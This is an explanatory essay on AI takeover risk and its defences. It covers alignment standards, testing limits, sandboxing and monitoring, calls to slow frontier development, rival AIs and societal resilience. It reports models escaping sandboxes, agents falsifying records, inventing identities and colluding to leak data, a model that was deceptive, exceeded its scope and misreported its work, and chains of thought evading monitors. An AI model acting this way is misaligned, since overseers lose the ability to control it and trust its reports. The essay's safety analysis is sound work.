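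| Type of advantage | What would have to happen for people to lose control |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over, without help from any other |
| Coordination | A group of agents that can work together all choose to do so |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately within a short period |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period |

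Carlsmith thinks people have a reasonable chance of preventing the unilateral type by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI. The coordination type is harder to prevent, but people may be able to cut off the channels agents would use to plan together. Cutting off those channels would not help against short-term correlation, because the agents need no contact with one another. For example, a war or natural disaster might improve the prospects of many agents at once, leading each to decide separately to act. When the failures are spread over a longer period, people have time to deal with one before the next begins.

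### What alignment would have to deliver

An AI could have a reason to take control even if it wished nobody harm. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has learned to value harmlessness, but in a form that includes minimising harm in the distant future. Its developers might never have intended it to look that far ahead. The AI might calculate that it could prevent more harm if it were in charge. Aligning it would mean making sure that its concern for the future did not outweigh its respect for people's right to decide.

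How strong that respect has to be depends on how easy a takeover would be. Carlsmith considers an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She might refrain because she likes her job, because she thinks stealing is wrong, or because she fears getting caught. An AI might hold back for similar reasons if it doubted it would succeed. But if it could take over easily and in many ways, it would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a way that didn't involve anything it was unwilling to do. Even a slight preference for being in control might then be enough to make it take over.

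This standard is demanding, but some descriptions of alignment exaggerate it. Few people would pass a test that required them to be trustworthy with unlimited power. In Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an AI has to turn down only the dangerous options it will actually meet, not every one imaginable.

The motives may not have to resemble human ones either. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* returns to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though they make bizarre mistakes that no person would make. He thinks AI systems with alien motives might be similar. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such systems to refuse power when they are smarter than humans, and he wants people to stop doing so as soon as they can.

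Carlsmith wants an AI that follows instructions. He thinks it is comparatively easy to write instructions that rule out sabotage, escape and takeover, since most reasonable instructions would plainly forbid them. He expects it to be harder to make the AI follow those instructions when it has a real chance to do otherwise. AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra suggest that how the instructions are written could matter too. One extra sentence prevented most of the attacks, but not all, and somebody had to think of adding it.

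Obedience creates its own danger, because an obedient AI would also serve a human who wanted to seize power. A general who attempts a coup needs soldiers to follow his orders, clerks to process them and engineers to keep the power running, and some of these people may refuse. If copies of a perfectly obedient AI did these jobs, none would refuse. A human would be in charge, so this would not be an AI takeover, but everyone else would still have lost control.

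Whether that AI counts as aligned depends on which people it should serve. If it should serve the citizens and not just the general, it has to refuse some orders, so it must judge which orders are legitimate. But an AI that relies on its own judgement might overrate it and refuse a legitimate correction. Developers could reduce this danger by training the AI to decline to help but take no further action. An AI that declines to help with a coup gains no power by declining, whereas one that tries to stop the coup might. This training would not protect anyone if the general could retrain the AI to stop refusing.

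### How close present methods come

No one has measured w for a takeover, but models misbehave in smaller ways far more often than once in a million opportunities. In AISI's July hacking tests, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in about a fifth of its runs, though the tests were unusual and it was not trying to take over anything. Anthropic and Meta have also reported models getting out of their sandboxes during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

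Developers disagree about how worried to be. In August OpenAI paused some of its model work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days earlier Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

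The clearest example of an alignment test changing a company's plans came the next month. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

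OpenAI's decision shows that companies can detect some misalignment before release and will sometimes give up a product because of it. It also shows that alignment doesn't automatically improve from one model to the next. These kinds of faults matter most for step 5, because people can't correct an AI that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

The more often training goes wrong, the less a test like this protects people. Suppose a test passes every well-aligned model and one badly aligned model in ten. If half of a company's new models are badly aligned, about 9 per cent of those that pass will be badly aligned. If nine in ten are, the figure rises to 47 per cent. A company that keeps producing models until one passes is selecting partly for good alignment and partly for faults its test can't detect.

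Testing before release may also be too late, since a model can do harm inside the company. The July attack came from models under test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. It also extended its monitoring to everything such models do during development, including the reasoning they write out as they work, called chains of thought.

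That kind of monitoring works only if the written reasoning is informative. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that the model respected safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its chain of thought had become harder to monitor. The model has more control over what appears there, and under adversarial conditions it can sometimes evade monitors designed to detect misbehaviour, so people are less able to check whether it is behaving well.

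A model may also realise that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in some of AISI's simulations. Good results are then less informative, because testers can't tell whether the model would have behaved as well if it had thought nobody was checking. Noticing a test doesn't prove that a model is pretending, since a model that behaves well anyway could notice it too.

Developers could avoid this problem if they could read a model's aims directly. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky calls this "digital neuroscience". He distinguishes basic mind-reading, which would reveal whether a model was being deceptive or pursuing an unintended aim, from a detailed understanding of its thought. He put the chance of achieving even the basic kind in time at around 50 per cent if transformative AI was less than ten years away.

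Carlsmith thinks that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, can be useful even if it never explains a model completely. But he doubts it can provide complete assurance soon. The methods that aim at a full explanation seem to him very far from achieving one, though he hopes large amounts of AI labour could speed up the work.

In practice, it is hard to be confident that a method has missed nothing important. There may also be a limit in principle, because people might be unable to grasp the concepts that a much more capable model uses.

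Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a more modest aim for the first AGI systems. It compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, in which bumpers along the gutters keep a poorly aimed ball in the lane. Developers who can't guarantee that a model is aligned might similarly be able to catch misalignment and correct it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this approach fairly well. The approach works only if people can detect and survive the failures, so it depends on s staying low while they do so.

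### Testing before the first real opportunity

Yudkowsky has long argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". They can learn from weaker systems, but once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, a bad enough error would leave nobody to learn from it. He considers this the main source of the danger, because he thinks people would eventually discover which ideas worked if they had unlimited attempts.

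Carlsmith agrees that there could be such a try, but thinks the phrase "critical try" can make the problem sound more unusual than it is. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might be poisoned and the drinker would not get a second chance. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. A critical try is frightening when there is a substantial chance of failure and people cannot learn enough beforehand.

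People sometimes succeed at complex projects on the first attempt, as with the moon landing. They work in similar but less dangerous conditions until they are confident about the real attempt. The main dispute is whether AI developers can do this too.

Optimists expect many smaller failures to come first. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a LessWrong post that collects replies to Yudkowsky, quotes the AI safety researcher Sam Marks, who objects that the "first critical try" framing plays down the value of trial and error on non-critical tries. Another reply in the post is that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers a chance to improve their methods. The July incidents fit this prediction. Agents falsified records and invented identities, but so clumsily that people found out within days or weeks, and researchers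 have been studying the incidents since.

Developers can also test an AI much more thoroughly than anyone can test a person. They can put the same model through a vast number of situations, change one detail at a time, and use other AI systems to search for bad behaviour. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where people trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a human to reject a chance at world domination.

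To be 95 per cent confident that a model misbehaves less than once in a million trials, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. For one in 100 million, they would need about 300 million. A company that serves millions of customers could run many short trials, but not millions of tasks that each take days.

A more serious difficulty is that the trials would have to resemble a real opportunity to take control. Testers can't safely give a model a real one, because it would be a catastrophe if the model took it. They have to infer what the model would do with a real opportunity from how it behaves when failure is harmless. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He doesn't consider it hopeless, since he is confident that his best friend would not kill him even though the friend has never had a good opportunity to do so.

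Several things make the inference harder to make about an AI than about a friend. Testers may not be able to tell whether a complicated piece of work is honest, and they may reward a model for deceiving them. They can't observe how a model would react to events that have not happened yet, such as the arrival of a much more capable successor. As models improve, fewer situations are safe enough to use in tests. A model good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run on any ordinary computer, whatever the testers ask it to do.

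Karnofsky names two of the problems after Lance Armstrong and King Lear. The cyclist Armstrong appeared drug-free because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use, and a test may likewise reward an AI for concealing bad behaviour. Lear had to judge what his daughters would do with power from how they behaved while he still had it. Lear's problem can arise without deception, because an AI could sincerely behave well while people were in charge and then act differently when they were not. Its developers would have had no way to observe the change in advance.

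Carlsmith thinks deliberate deception is the hardest part to deal with. A model pretending to be aligned would try to behave exactly as an aligned one does, so observing its behaviour might not be enough to tell them apart. Few other sciences have this problem. Engineers may find it hard to inspect a faulty nuclear reactor, for example, but they don't have to worry that the reactor is deceiving them.

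It may also be unclear when the critical try begins. Carlsmith expects that an AI's chance of successfully taking over might rise gradually over a series of models, so that no model is clearly the first that could do it. Developers might then unknowingly release a model that could take over, and treat its good behaviour as proof that they had solved the problem. That behaviour would be some evidence for their methods, but they would also need to be right about the next, more capable model.

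## Other ways to lower the danger

A developer that has to be right about the aims of every new model is in a weak position, so many specialists want people to depend less on those aims. Some would limit what AI systems can do, and some would delay the most dangerous abilities. Others hope that rival AIs will keep one another in check, or that society can absorb an attack and recover. Readers can judge each measure by which of the five steps it would block, and for how long.

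### Limiting what an AI can do

Many ways to limit what an AI can do are old and simple. An operator can keep a power station's controls off any network that an AI can reach. A company can give an agent only the passwords its job requires, and a bank can insist that a person approve every large payment. Software makers can repair vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. These measures don't depend on the AI's goals and are easier to inspect than those goals.

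The July attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for ways to lower the danger other than alignment. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. They conclude that extra investment would probably do more good in control than in alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took too few precautions, but deny that thirty-year-old security methods are enough. They think controlling more capable agents will also require investment in new methods.

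Both organisations whose tests went wrong in July have since tightened their limits. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and separating its networks, so that breaking into one service does not give a model access to the internet. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After one of the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In late August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

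AISI used to give agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, but its staff now have to justify granting it. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. AISI writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". These changes are an attempt to avoid what Carlsmith calls vulnerability to motivations.

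However, OpenAI had also tested the sandbox that failed. The agents got out by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities. Builders can use AI to look for such flaws first, but attackers can use it too, and it is not obvious who gains more.

Suppose a program has 200 flaws within reach of current models, and one search finds 95 per cent of them. The makers search first and repair 190, leaving 10 for an attacker with the same model. If the makers' search missed those 10 by chance, the attacker will probably find nearly all of them, though the makers could have found them by searching twice. If the model can't recognise flaws of that kind, the attacker will find none, but someone with a stronger model might find all 10. Defenders therefore do well while they have the best model and use it first. They may lack that advantage against a new model inside the company that built it, where Cotra's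 route to takeover begins.

The history of automated security tools offers a hopeful precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that these tools have for years been better than people at finding flaws. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program vast numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks it. Anyone can download such tools for free, yet they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. During the transition, worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Fuzzers also don't choose targets or plan attacks, so the precedent is better evidence that defenders can catch up than that they will do so in time. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI agents might tip the balance towards attackers.

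Human approval has a different weakness, which is that people would have too much to approve. In July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person who spent a minute on each would need almost 1,200 hours, or nearly seven months of full-time work. People would have to check only a sample or let another AI choose what they see, in which case the safeguard would depend on that AI. They may also have too little time to act. A 30-minute deadline would have been short enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which took hours to spread, but not the intrusion that compromised three servers in 13 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be automatic in severe cases.

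Limits mainly obstruct step 1, but they also help against step 2 by confining an intruder. They work until a model finds a way around them, and a model did so in less than a day with the software service that OpenAI rebuilt in July. OpenAI does not treat limits as a replacement for alignment. It is also training its models to stop when a task is broken, to distrust instructions from agents without authority, and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

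### Delaying the ability

One way to avoid an AI takeover is not to build an AI capable of one. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

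The letter's signers want an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow AI development everywhere at once, though they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. Society may need more time if that happens, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the means to slow everyone together do not yet exist.

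In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes a count in which signers of the letter made up about 10 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

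The signers gave different reasons. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. A signer from Google DeepMind, listed as Xerxes, came closest to the argument for step 5 when he wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

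Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thought the letter was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this sharply about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. He wanted the letter to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi also preferred that wording, but expected that many fewer people would sign a letter with the word "stop" in it.

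The main objection is competition, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented values for how well one company does, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Racing is better for the company whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. But suppose the company fears losing control of its own AI if it races, so that racing against a slow rival is worth only 2. The company now does best by slowing down if its rival does. It needs good evidence of what the rival is doing, but no longer needs the threat of punishment to keep it from cheating. The tools requested in the letter could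 provide that evidence.

The letter shows that many AI researchers share this fear, but investors and governments may not. According to Axios, about 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. American companies and officials also worry that China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down.

Open-weight models make a slowdown harder to coordinate, because more developers would have to agree. Suppose these models are six months behind those of the leading companies. If the leaders stopped and the open-weight developers continued at full speed, the gap would close in six months. If the leaders only halved their pace, it would close in a year. It might take longer, because some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, and would progress more slowly if the leaders did. Anthropic wants a crackdown on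 industrial-scale distillation but, as Willison reports, says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also objects that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while the techniques for building AI are widely known. Governments might therefore have to keep tightening the rules, first on releases, then on open-weight models and perhaps on the movement of researchers. A cheaper way to train models could still make these rules ineffective, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on them and neglected its other defences. The comparison with uranium is too pessimistic about the strongest models, because they need large numbers of specialised chips, and Barnett and colleagues found no technical obstacle to tracking these chips. The comparison is more convincing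 for smaller models, which run on ordinary hardware.

Pressure for a slowdown grew in September. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to agree at once on a framework for pacing development, and to work together until progress on alignment and safety had clearly overtaken progress on capability. A week later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must make models more capable at a slower rate so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) lists Altman among the supporters of a voluntary slowdown, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The release shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a voluntary slowdown is happening. It does not prove that anyone broke a promise, since Amodei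 had said that progress would still seem fast.

An agreement between governments could be easier to check. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that talks about urgent safety concerns and shared research could make it easier to keep AI under human control despite the two countries' rivalry. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The promise is about who makes decisions, so a country could keep it while developing AI as fast as possible.

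A slowdown would delay steps 1 to 3 together, for as long as the important developers kept to it. It would not remove abilities that models already have, so it comes too late to block much of step 1. It also would not guarantee that anyone used the extra time well. One commenter quoted by thezvi used to think a delay was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers. Six extra months might now be far more useful than they once were, though less so if people could not trust the agents' research.

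### AIs that check one another

Slowing the leaders tends to keep power distributed much as it is now. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and science fiction writer Naam (2026) prefers to spread power by having many people and organisations hold capable AI. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk. Many people who work on AI safety would rather have a few models under tight control.

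The argument for his view is that no AI can dominate the world while others nearly as capable oppose it. An AI with different aims would usually lose if another took over, so it would have a reason to expose the attempt. Its owners could also use it for defence. Having several such AIs would also protect people against a human dictator with an obedient AI, which aligning AI to be obedient would not do.

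Having many AIs helps most if they don't all fail in the same way. Suppose a plot can succeed only if ten AI systems all keep quiet, and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten keep quiet is about 3 per cent if they decide independently, but 70 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike. The benefit therefore depends on the number of independently built models.

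In July the agents cooperated readily, but most were copies of one model, so the incident gives little evidence of how rivals would behave. OpenAI found that some agents running a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined in and copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents with different tasks also offered each other their skills in exchange for help. So neither a different model nor a different task was enough to stop agents from cooperating, though all of them came from one company and had similar training.

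A few agents also resisted, destroying things to stop others from transferring private data, which is roughly what supporters of rival AIs hope for. But no agent is known to have tried to tell a human. An AI that quietly obstructs another can prevent some harm, but people need a warning to fix the cause.

Real rivals could also strike a bargain. Competing companies have often agreed to fix prices because each earned more that way. Two AIs with different aims might likewise each accept half of the world's resources rather than risk losing a fight, and people would have no part in the deal. Price-fixing agreements often collapse because members cheat, and agreements between AIs might too. Nobody knows whether AIs could make credible promises more easily than companies can.

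Spreading capable AI also means more people can misuse it and more systems can go wrong. In the reliability formula, this raises N, the number of opportunities, in the hope of lowering s, the chance that any given attempt succeeds. Naam replies that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the balance between attack and defence, so it could be good in some fields and terrible in others.

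Rivalry among AIs could block steps 2 and 3 when a single AI acts alone, until one AI gets far ahead or several combine. This still depends on alignment, because at least some of the AIs must be willing to side with people. But it requires less than step 5, because not every model would have to be reliable, as long as they did not all fail at once.

### Resilience and institutions

Another group doubts that events will move as fast as the takeover argument suggests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a "normal" but important technology, like electricity or the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation based on a similar view. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its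 effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. They favour many kinds of defence, "of which alignment is only one part", and call resilience the most neglected.

Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Similar delays could slow an AI seeking power. A government that hands its work to AI has to buy systems, rewrite procedures and overcome opposition, and each delay gives people a chance to notice trouble. Kapoor and Narayanan see the July incidents as support for this view. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and it drew a fierce reaction.

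Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. To build it, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends extending AI-assisted security testing to the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and paying experts to report vulnerabilities in those systems. These measures help whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign state or an AI that nobody controls. Unlike limits on a developer's own models, they still work once a dangerous model is available to everyone.

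Resilience also does not depend on deterring the attacker. Generous, Cook and Pruet, three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. Threats of retaliation work on governments because they have cities and armies to lose. A backup power supply works regardless of what the attacker values.

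The Knight First Amendment Institute essay blames politics for the neglect of resilience despite its usefulness, since a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Generous and colleagues add that governments have long been reluctant to spend scarce resources on threats that may never materialise.

The biggest weakness of this position is that if organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to defend themselves. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges. Generous and colleagues write that defence planning relies on both the pace of building weapons and the pace of scientific progress, and they expect AI to put the two out of step. Construction of America's newest class of missile submarine, for example, began in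 2020, and the first should be finished in 2031. Slow institutions are therefore reassuring if an AI has to wait for people to hand over power, but worrying if it can break into their systems.

Even the handover may be fast in some places. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, report that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of America's critical infrastructure, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can protect themselves against the risks. This is the worst combination for step 3.

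Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking. The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to their inference that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects are gradual. It also calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, yet accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest, since Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem that needs new research.

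Resilience mainly blocks step 3, by making it harder to turn disruption into power. It also helps against step 2 by letting people shut systems down and rebuild them. Some resilience measures could last much longer than a software repair. For example, a valve that can be turned by hand stays useful when a company releases a better AI model, as long as an engineer is still employed to operate it.

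Other measures depend on AI. Hospitals and small agencies cannot hire enough security experts to respond to attacks within minutes, so many will need AI agents to monitor and repair their networks. Because those agents will need permission to read the organisation's data, change its software and disconnect its machines, using them to defend against outsiders creates the insider problem that Martin and Mercer describe.
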